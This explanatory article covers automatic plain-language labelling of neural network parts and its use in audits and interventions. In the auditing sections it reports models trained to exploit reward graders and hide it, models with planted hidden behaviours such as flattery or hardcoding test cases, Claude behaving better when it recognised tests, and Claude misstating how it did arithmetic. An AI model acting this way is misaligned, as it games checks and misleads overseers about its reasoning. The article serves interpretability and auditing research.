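# Labelling the parts of neural networks in plain language: what it is for and what stands in the way

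## What a part of a network is, and what it means to label one

A neural network is a large calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Training produces no documentation, so researchers can read every number in a finished network without learning what any of them is for. One approach is to divide the network into pieces small enough to study one at a time and describe each one briefly in ordinary words. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of such descriptions in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. A *part* is any piece of a trained network that researchers can study by itself (papers also call it a submodule, a component or a unit), and its *label* is the description. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer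 the algorithms that networks learn.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark for automatic labelling methods, names three uses for such labels: they can surface failures, guide interventions and "perhaps even explain important model behaviors". Suppose a bank's loan model contains a part that activates on the names of certain neighbourhoods. A label describing this would expose a failure that the bank's accuracy figures might hide, and engineers would know which part to try switching off. If they could also trace how that part and others led to the refusal of one application, they could explain the model's behaviour. A single good label can be enough to find a fault, but an explanation needs labels for many parts and an account of how they connect, so the "perhaps even" is reasonable.

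Schwettmann and colleagues observed in 2023 that most descriptions of a network's mechanisms concerned small models or narrow phenomena and had taken a lot of human labour. They expected that labelling all the human-interpretable sub-computations in larger and more complex models would "almost certainly require" tools that generate and check descriptions automatically. Their claim covers only sub-computations that a person could understand if someone described them, and researchers still disagree about how much of a network these make up.

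### Neurons and attention heads

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of *d* numbers at each token's position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

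Every layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, also known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Feldhus and Kopf give the feed-forward network in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$h = \mathrm{act}(xW_1)\,W_2$$

Here *x* is the vector at one position after the attention step. The matrix $W_1$ expands it from *d* numbers to $d_{ff}$ numbers, typically 4*d*. The function act works on each of those numbers separately; ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The matrix $W_2$ then brings the result back to *d* numbers.

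A **neuron** is one of the $d_{ff}$ numbers in the middle. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that served as the test subject for much early labelling work, *d* is 1,600 and every layer has 6,400 neurons. It helps to write the formula out neuron by neuron, with $w_j$ for column *j* of $W_1$ and $u_j$ for row *j* of $W_2$ (and leaving out the small constant terms that some models add):

$$a_j = \mathrm{act}(x \cdot w_j), \qquad h = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_{d_{ff}}u_{d_{ff}}$$

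The neuron's activation, $a_j$, is large when *x* points strongly in the direction $w_j$. The layer then adds the fixed vector $u_j$, scaled by $a_j$, to its output, and this scaled vector is what the neuron contributes to the rest of the network.

Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as firing when $a_j$ is above zero. Many recent models multiply each activation by a second weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, so activations can also be well below zero. A strongly negative activation adds a large multiple of $-u_j$. Some researchers therefore label a neuron's positive and negative directions separately and call each a neuron pole.

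The formula uses information from only one position in the text. Attention moves information between positions; feed-forward layers do not, as Arora (2022) points out in *Some intuitions about transformers*. Each layer has several **attention heads** that work in parallel. A head gives a weight to each position up to and including the current one, forms a weighted mixture of information from the vectors there, and adds the mixture to the current vector. Neurons higher up then operate on the information that the heads below them have brought in. In "The ferry was late because it had engine trouble", a head can carry information about the ferry to the position of "it", and a later neuron can respond to ferries there, even though the word itself has nothing to do with boats. Anyone labelling that neuron has to read the surrounding text as well as the word on which it fires.

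Attention heads can have labels too. Feldhus and Kopf report that in a translation model Voita and colleagues studied in 2019, some heads attended to adjacent tokens, some followed syntactic dependencies and some focused on rare words.

### SAE features and circuits

Neurons and heads come with the architecture, but researchers can also construct parts of their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, from the activations of the first, a large dictionary of directions $e_1, e_2, \dots$ and rewrites each activation vector *v* as a sum of a few of them:

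$$v \approx f_1e_1 + f_2e_2 + \dots$$

On any given input, almost all the coefficients $f_i$ are zero. Each direction is called an **SAE feature**, and $f_i$ is its activation. Researchers hope that a feature will match a single concept more often than a neuron does. The dictionaries are large, and the published ones used in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) have roughly 16,000 to 128,000 features each. The sum is only approximate, so even a complete set of feature labels would leave out whatever the SAE fails to reproduce.

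A **circuit** is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. One well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced by hand the attention heads that produce the answer and described each class of head. In 2025, Feldhus and Kopf still regarded fully automatic descriptions of arbitrary circuits as an open challenge.

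### What a label asserts

The weights specify exactly what a neuron computes. A label replaces that specification with a few words, which makes it a hypothesis. It implies predictions about how the neuron will respond to inputs nobody has yet run through the network, and those predictions can be wrong.

Even a one-word label such as "ferries" can stand for different hypotheses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept from the claim that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept. For "ferries", the second claim means that the model's handling of ferries depends on the neuron and would change if someone altered its activation. The first claim could be true and the second false if the rest of the network made no use of the neuron.

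Much the same distinction applies to labels. An **input-side label** describes what makes a part activate. An **output-side label** describes what the activation does to the model's output. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented labels that GPT-4 had written for every neuron in GPT-2, all of them input-side, and gave an example of what such labels leave open. The label "activates on full stops" would be correct whether the neuron serves to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences.

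### The recipe, on one invented neuron

To label a neuron in a middle layer of a language model, a researcher might run a large collection of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token and keep the passages where it is highest. These passages are called **exemplars**. They might include "the last ferry to Mull had gone", "we queued for the 7:40 ferry" and "a ferry crossing of two hours", all with activations between 8 and 9. All of them mention ferries, so the researcher labels the neuron "ferries", then tests the label on sentences that were not used to choose it.

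| New sentence | Prediction from "ferries" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry was late again. | high | 8.1 |
| She rowed the dinghy ashore. | near zero | 0.1 |
| We just caught the night train to Vienna. | near zero | 6.7 |
| The yard broke up the old ferry for scrap. | high | 0.4 |

The late ferry and the dinghy give the predicted results, but the train and the scrapyard do not. The neuron responds to the sentence about the train, so it responds to more than ferries. It doesn't respond to the one about the scrapyard, so a mention of a ferry is not always enough. The label "journeys by scheduled transport" would fit all four results. But the researcher chose that label after seeing these results, so it should be tested on new sentences, perhaps one about a bus timetable and one about a hired car.

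The first label was wrong because the exemplars were only the passages that activated the neuron most strongly, and these featured ferries rather than trains. A common precaution, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, is to add some passages that activate the neuron less strongly. It matters just as much that the researcher tried a sentence that should not have activated the neuron if "ferries" were the right label, because the sentence about the late ferry alone would have confirmed it.

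All of this concerns the input side. For the output side, the researcher can hold the activation at a high value while the model continues a neutral opening such as "I think". If the continuations keep turning to cancellations and refunds, then "travel disruption" is a fair output-side label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use a cheaper method that needs no text at all. They take the direction *v* that belongs to the part ($u_j$, in the case of a neuron) and pass it straight through the model's final normalisation step and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

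$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

The part promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. This scoring ignores anything later layers might do with the direction, so the result is a correlation, whereas holding the activation high is an experiment on the running model.

In real models, what activates a feature can differ just as much from what the feature promotes. One feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues present activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. A label describing only one of these facts would be puzzling or misleading, but together they suggest that the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

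For other features, the two sides are nearly the same. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes an input score to find these features. To compute it, one takes up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and records the token in each where the activation peaks. The score is the fraction of those tokens that are also among the top tokens when the feature is projected onto the vocabulary. A high score suggests that the feature mostly captures information directly from the input, so a single label may be enough for both sides.

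### Parts with more than one meaning

A part is **polysemantic** when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The invented neuron had a single theme, but it would be polysemantic if half its exemplars came from jam recipes. No single short description fits such a part well, and a researcher who reads only a few exemplars may miss some of the things it responds to.

**Superposition** is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. Simple networks trained on toy tasks often do this, according to *Superposition, memorization, and double descent*. Polysemantic neurons had persuaded much of the field of the hypothesis, but Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire denies that superposition caused them, in an October 2026 essay quoted in Zvi's *I Can See Everything*.

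Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary entry by the researcher Neel Nanda that distinguishes them. For example, two neurons might represent exactly two concepts, one as "both activations up" and the other as "one up, one down". Each neuron responds to both concepts, but there is no superposition because there are as many neurons as concepts.

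### A label is not the model's own account

Chatbots readily give plain-language explanations of how they reached an answer, and asking for one is far less work than labelling the network's parts. However, these explanations need not match the computation that produced the answer, because they are more output from the same network. Feldhus and Kopf conclude from a series of recent studies that language models' free-text explanations are more plausible than those from other methods, but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

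Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude, the company's language model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found parallel paths, one computing the approximate sum and another determining its last digit, which combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this may be because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

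The evidence for a label comes from the activations researchers record and from what happens when they change them. A second language model may write the label, perhaps badly, but anyone can check it against the activations. Researchers can also use labelled parts to check a model's account of its own reasoning. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as a step in a problem, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step of computing the square root of 64, so the written working was faithful. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation.

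## Using labels to find failures

To look for failures, an auditor first labels every part of the network, or of a few layers. The auditor can then search the labels for something that should not be there, such as neighbourhood names in a loan model. If the model has already given a wrong answer, the auditor can instead run that input again, list the parts that were most active or contributed most to the answer, and look for labels unrelated to the question.

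A search like this only finds parts that might be at fault, since a part can respond to neighbourhood names without affecting any decision. So the auditor reads the part's exemplars to see whether the label is right, then switches the part off or changes the input, and checks whether the decisions change.

Testing the model's outputs takes much less work than labelling its parts, and is usually the better method when someone already suspects a particular failure. But a test covers only the inputs its designers thought of. If the test applications come from the same biased records as the training data, a model that relies on neighbourhood names will do well on them. Labels could lead the auditor to the part responsible even if no test application exposes the fault.

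### MILAN

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, carried out all of these steps on image models. Earlier automatic methods picked each label from a fixed list of concepts, so they could not find anything that wasn't on it. Their method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), produces free text instead.

Most of the networks were convolutional, so each neuron produces an activation at every location in the image. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images with the highest activations and marks the regions where the neuron fired. The researchers collected these sets for about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models. Three crowd workers per set each described it in one sentence. The workers often disagreed about how general to be. For one neuron, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and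 "brown snakes".

The researchers trained two models on these 60,000 descriptions. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person who sees the exemplars *E* would write the description *d*. The other works from the text alone and estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write *d* for any neuron at all. MILAN takes 50 candidates that are likely under the first model and chooses the one with the highest

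$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

Suppose a neuron responds to splashes of water, and the two models give these (invented) probabilities:

| *d* | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | $\log p(d \mid E)$ | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects | 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.00 | −2.21 |
| splashes of water | 0.04 | 0.0001 | −3.22 | −1.38 |

Captioning alone would pick "objects", because people might write that about almost any set of pictures. The second term corrects for this by subtracting $\log p(d)$, which is very negative for a rare phrase, so rare phrases gain a lot and generic labels gain little. With λ = 1, the score would be the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more likely the description becomes given the exemplars. At that strength, the rule also penalises ordinary words like "the" and tends to produce clumsy phrases, so the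 researchers used a smaller λ.

On four networks kept out of training, the rule brought the labels closer to the human ones than plain captioning did. The gain was between 0.01 and 0.08 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN still got some labels badly wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for a neuron that responded to brass instruments. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes MILAN as brittle and often poor outside its training data. The paper's method generates new pictures from each candidate label and checks how strongly the neuron responds to them.

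Hernandez and colleagues regarded the comparison with human labels as a sanity check, and held that the real test was whether the labels gave users information they could act on. Some publishers of image datasets blur faces to protect privacy, so the researchers first audited whether models trained on blurred pictures still learn to detect faces. They took 12 classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and their counterparts trained on the ordinary version. They labelled some of the neurons in each, searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected every match by hand.

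The ordinary models had 213 face neurons in total, and those trained on blurred faces had 142, only about a third fewer. Several of the face neurons in the second group responded mostly to women's faces or to Asian faces. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this, since the classifiers' job is to name objects. However, the researchers did not switch these neurons off, so it is unclear whether the models use faces to classify anything.

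In their second test, Hernandez and colleagues deliberately caused a failure and tried to remove it. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with 1,000 images of each, and wrote the correct name in the corner of half the images. In the test images, the name was random and usually wrong. The classifier scored 58.8% on these, against 69.9% on images without the misleading text. Ordinary validation would have missed the problem because the validation images came from the training set, where the text was always correct.

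The researchers examined 1,024 neurons, 300 of which had labels containing "text", "word" or "letter". They switched off each of the 300 alone to measure how much validation accuracy fell, then removed them one after another, starting with those that had reduced it least. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they applied the same ordering to all neurons, regardless of label, the gain was less than one point, so the labels did help.

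But 13 neurons was the best stopping point on the misleading test images, which someone looking for an unknown failure would not have. A rule based only on validation accuracy stopped at 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points. Either way, more than half of the 11-point loss remained, even though the researchers had planted the failure and knew which words to search for.

They also searched for labels whose words have little in common, and found a neuron for animals and vehicles in a classifier trained on ImageNet. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier's output was "amphibian", which in ImageNet is a class of amphibious vehicles. They read this as a confusion of vehicles with animals, but it was a much smaller mistake. The label may well be right about the neuron, but this output is weak evidence that the classifier confuses the two.

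### Searches in language models

The research lab Transluce applied this approach to a modern chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released labels that another language model wrote for both poles of all 458,752 neurons in the chatbot. Transluce also built Monitor, an interface that shows users the labels of the neurons behind a particular answer.

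In Monitor's best-known case, Llama made an arithmetic mistake common among chatbots of the time, ranking 9.11 above decimals such as 9.9. The labels Monitor showed concerned the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and verse 11 of a Bible chapter comes after verse 9. When the researchers silenced neurons with such labels, the model gave the right answer.

This is good evidence that the neurons contributed to the error, but weaker evidence that the model was treating the numbers as verses. Choi and colleagues wrote their labels using only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and they warn that a behaviour sometimes depends on weaker activations. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" could also respond, more weakly, to any pair of numbers with a punctuation mark between them.

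In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic graders that reward models during training, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model in an auditing game, without knowing what kind of failure to expect. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. These three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and used SAE features along with unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model.

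The game therefore shows that access is valuable, but not how much of that value comes from the labels and how much from the training data. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning and needs no access to the model's activations, was a good baseline for the task. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised.

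Labels have a clearer advantage when the failure casts doubt on the tests themselves. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic investigated this for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The researchers looked for SAE features that, over the course of training, had become more active on tests for misaligned behaviour, and found some with labels about fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed internal representations of this kind, Claude misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Claude sometimes said in its answers that it seemed to be in a test, but these remarks could not show whether its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

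### Are simpler tools as good?

AuditBench compares tools on many planted failures. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models in all. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

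The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the target model's activations. They relied on a helper model to write many varied prompts in unusual formats. One made the target continue raw text, and another supplied the opening words of its reply.

SAE labels brought little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the target, collected the labels of the most active features and discarded positions where the labels had no common theme. It did help with one group of models, which had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. Labels about AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, compared with 15 for two of the prompt-writing tools.

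Another behaviour was cheating on programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE tool produced a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on the label. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that agents may make better use of the evidence a tool provides as they improve.

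Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already published a discouraging result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in the prompts that users send to a chatbot, Gemma 2 9B. The standard tool for such a job is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector *v*, with weights fitted to examples that people have already sorted:

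$$s = w \cdot v + b$$

The alternative was a sparse probe, which uses only *k* of the SAE's feature activations:

$$s = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots + c_k f_k + b$$

A reader could see what the detector relies on from the labels of the *k* features. The researchers also hoped that a detector made of a few meaningful concepts would pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. To check this, they trained the probes on some jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on others. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

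The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Sparse probes with about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These did significantly worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the information the task needs. Partly because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

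*Position* (2025) defends SAEs by arguing that the negative results come from tasks where researchers specify the concept in advance, whereas SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts. Someone with thousands of sorted examples of harmful intent already knows what to look for, and a linear probe can use every number in the vector to find it. Marks adds that even an SAE that decomposed the activations perfectly might not yield sparse probes that generalise better.

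The DeepMind team's experience partly supports this. Using sparse probes, they noticed accidental differences in format between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, so they cleaned up the data. Smith and colleagues note that the cleanup may have helped the linear probes too, which could otherwise have learned the same differences. They also think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

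*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple baselines were about as good as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at spotting accidental correlations and poor data. A companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

AuditBench is a fairer test of the defenders' claim than probing was, because its investigator doesn't know which behaviour to look for. SAE labels still did not help much. But all 14 behaviours show up in the models' output once someone uses the right prompt, which favours tools that try many prompts. The benchmark has nothing like the Claude case, where the behaviour looks fine but the reason for it is in doubt. Labels seem most likely to be worth the effort for failures of that sort, though there is much less evidence about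 those failures, and it is hard to confirm a finding when nobody planted the failure.

### When the search finds nothing

A search of the labels can miss the relevant part of a network because its label is poor. Feldhus and Kopf note that GPT-4 wrote 307,200 labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons, but only about 1,000 of those labels predicted activations well enough to get a simulation score of 0.8 or more. A search can also miss a good label that uses different words. For example, someone who searches for "text", "word" and "letter" will miss "signs and screens", a label that MILAN gave to one neuron.

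The failure may also have no single part to label, because a network can spread a concept over many neurons and an SAE's dictionary may not include it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for around 71% of the variance in the data. So a dictionary can reproduce activations fairly well and still lack most of the concepts behind them.

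Searches that start from active parts also depend on which inputs are used. For example, the 50 general prompts in AuditBench's SAE tool might never activate a feature that matters only when a user mentions a particular law.

How much reassurance an empty search should give depends on how often the method finds such a failure when there is one. Call that rate *s*, and let *q* be the probability of a failure before the search. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

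$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

If *q* is 30%, a method that finds 95% of such failures lowers the probability to 2%. One that finds half of them, as the SAE tool did in its best case on AuditBench, lowers it to 18%, and one that finds 8% lowers it only to 28%.

Researchers can estimate *s* by planting failures and counting how many an auditor finds, but the estimate depends heavily on how they plant them. In AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group's failures better resemble those of future models, and they suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

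## Using labels to choose interventions

An auditor who has found the part causing a failure can try to correct the model by ablating the part (switching it off) or steering with it (pushing its activation up or down). Retraining is the usual alternative, but it needs examples of the right behaviour and changes many weights at once. Someone who wants a model to stop doing something can instead search for the parts whose labels mention that behaviour, and ablate or steer with only those.

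Researchers already select parts by keywords in their labels. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) narrows its candidates for steering by discarding SAE features whose public labels contain words such as "punctuation", "code" or "math". This method relies on labels being a good guide to how parts affect the output, but most published labels describe the inputs that activate a part.

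### Ablation and steering

Let *h* be the activation vector at one position in the text, *v* the direction of an SAE feature, and *f* the feature's activation there. The two interventions are

$$\text{ablation: } h' = h - fv \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α suppresses the feature. Clamping, a third option, holds the activation at a chosen value *m* by adding $(m - f)v$, so ablation is clamping to zero. For a neuron, ablation removes the term $a_ju_j$ from the layer's output.

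Ablation changes nothing at positions where the feature is inactive, because *f* is zero there. Steering with a fixed α changes every position it is applied to, including those where the feature is inactive. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, amplified a feature labelled "philosophy-of-mind" in the small chatbot Qwen3-1.7B, vocabulary from that field appeared in recipes and explanations of car engines.

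The right strength depends on the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the activation vectors in the layers they steered had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen and 35 in a version of Llama. An α of 10 would therefore be a large push in Llama and a negligible one in Qwen. If α is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature labelled as about purchasing, the model wrote a sentence about buying property. With a stronger push, it repeated the word "purchase" over and over.

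Damage to unrelated abilities can be harder to predict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three Qwen features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". When they suppressed any one of them, the model still gave sensible instructions for making tomato soup or changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, the instructions stayed grammatical, but placeholders replaced the content. A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions, so the damage depended on the directions as well as the size of the push.

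Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing text with real content. That may be too strong, because they subtracted a fixed amount at every position, which can push a feature well below zero, outside its normal range. Ablation would be a better test of whether the model needs the features. But the experiment shows that steering with three features together can ruin a soup recipe, even when their labels look harmless.

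Such damage is also easy to miss. Researchers often check steered text for loops and unusual lengths. In some of these experiments, these checks found no degenerate text, even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

### SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that labels can guide an intervention. It introduces SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), a procedure in which a person reads about the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes those that should be irrelevant.

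The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender. The training labels could not show whether the researchers wanted it to learn profession or gender.

They first looked for the features that affected the classifier's decisions. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss *m*, a measure of its error, when someone switches the feature off. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, but the gradient gives an estimate for many features at once:

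$$\text{effect of ablation} \approx -f\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}$$

If a feature's activation is 2 and each unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.3, switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version of this estimate that averages the gradient over ten steps between the feature's actual activation and zero.

This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers read its exemplars and looked at which tokens' probabilities changed most when they switched it off. One feature activated on words related to women in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept another that activated on "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and removed them. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same one-sided data.

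They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table's gender column shows the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against gender instead of profession, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
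| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Restricted to 20 profession keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, even though SHIFT never used that data. The researchers also tried removing the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, so choosing features by reading about them had worked as well as choosing them with gender labels. By contrast, ablating MILAN's text neurons recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to misleading text.

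This is probably partly because SHIFT does not rely on labels to show which features matter. The gradient calculation had already identified the features that affected the decisions, and the person only had to judge whether each one was about profession. The person also saw evidence of how each feature affected the output, which a label written from exemplars would have left out.

The task was also fairly easy, since it involved two professions and one conspicuous bias, and a much simpler method achieved most of the improvement. That method, the classifier in the fourth row of the table, uses only how closely a biography resembles words such as "hospital" and "tenure". Marks and colleagues measured only classification accuracy, so it is unclear how the ablation would have affected Pythia's other abilities. They could not run SHIFT on neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable.

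### What activates a feature and what it causes

An input-side label can mislead someone planning an intervention. One example is feature 5635 in a layer 19 SAE for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. Its exemplars led to the label "References to political events and milestones", but when Gur-Arieh and colleagues labelled it by its effect on the output, their description was about days, weeks, weekends and months.

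Suppose a developer wants Gemma to talk less about politics. A search for "political" would find this feature, but suppressing it would mostly affect words for periods of time. Another developer, who wants to change how the model talks about weekends, could use the feature but would not find it by searching the exemplar labels. The two labels make more sense together. Perhaps the feature helps the model say when a political event happened or how long it lasted.

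Gur-Arieh and colleagues produced output-side labels in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary projection described earlier.

The second method measures what happens in the running model. The researchers passed 32 short random passages through it, clamped the feature to a high value *m*, and passed the same passages through again. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, they averaged the change in its score $\ell_t$ over all *N* positions *p*:

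$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\left[\ell_t(p \mid f = m) - \ell_t(p)\right]$$

GPT-4o mini then wrote a label from the tokens whose scores had changed most. For feature 5635, this label was also mainly about weeks and weekends, which supports the result from the projection.

They then tested the labels on both the input and output sides. For the input test, another language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five than on the second.

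For the output test, the subject model continued three neutral openings while the researchers steered it with the feature. They used four strengths, two positive and two negative, which gave 12 texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. They then gave a judge model the label and all three sets of texts, and it had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

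A fair comparison requires steering each feature about equally strongly, but the same activation can be large for one feature and small for another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength until the steered model's next-token probabilities differed from the normal ones by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

The next table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test. The Gemma columns are for SAE features from the residual stream (the vector that passes from layer to layer), and the Llama columns are for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

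| Source of the label | Gemma, input | Gemma, output | Llama, input | Llama, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Projection onto the vocabulary | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Change in token scores | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| One label written from all the evidence | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| The three labels joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

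Among labels made from one kind of evidence, those from exemplars were the best on the input side and the worst on the output side. Combining the evidence improved the labels on both sides for Gemma. For the Llama neurons, the combinations beat exemplars on the output side but were no better than the projection alone.

The output scores are less impressive than they look, because the judge could guess. If it recognises the right texts for a fraction *k* of labels and guesses for the rest, the score is

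$$s = k + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{3s-1}{2}$$

On this assumption, the exemplar labels really identified the effect of about 24% of the Gemma features and 5% of the Llama neurons. Joining the three labels raises the Gemma figure to about 50%, and projection raises the Llama figure to about 19%. Even with the best labels, a developer would therefore have to guess the effect of about half the features and most of the neurons.

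Choosing exemplar labels more carefully does little to close the gap. For the Llama neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested labels from Transluce, which had written several candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, more often than any other kind, but scored only 39% on the output test. A label chosen because it predicts a neuron's activations need not predict the neuron's effects. Yet ten of the studies in the survey by Feldhus and Kopf scored labels by simulated activations, and only three tested them by intervening in the model.

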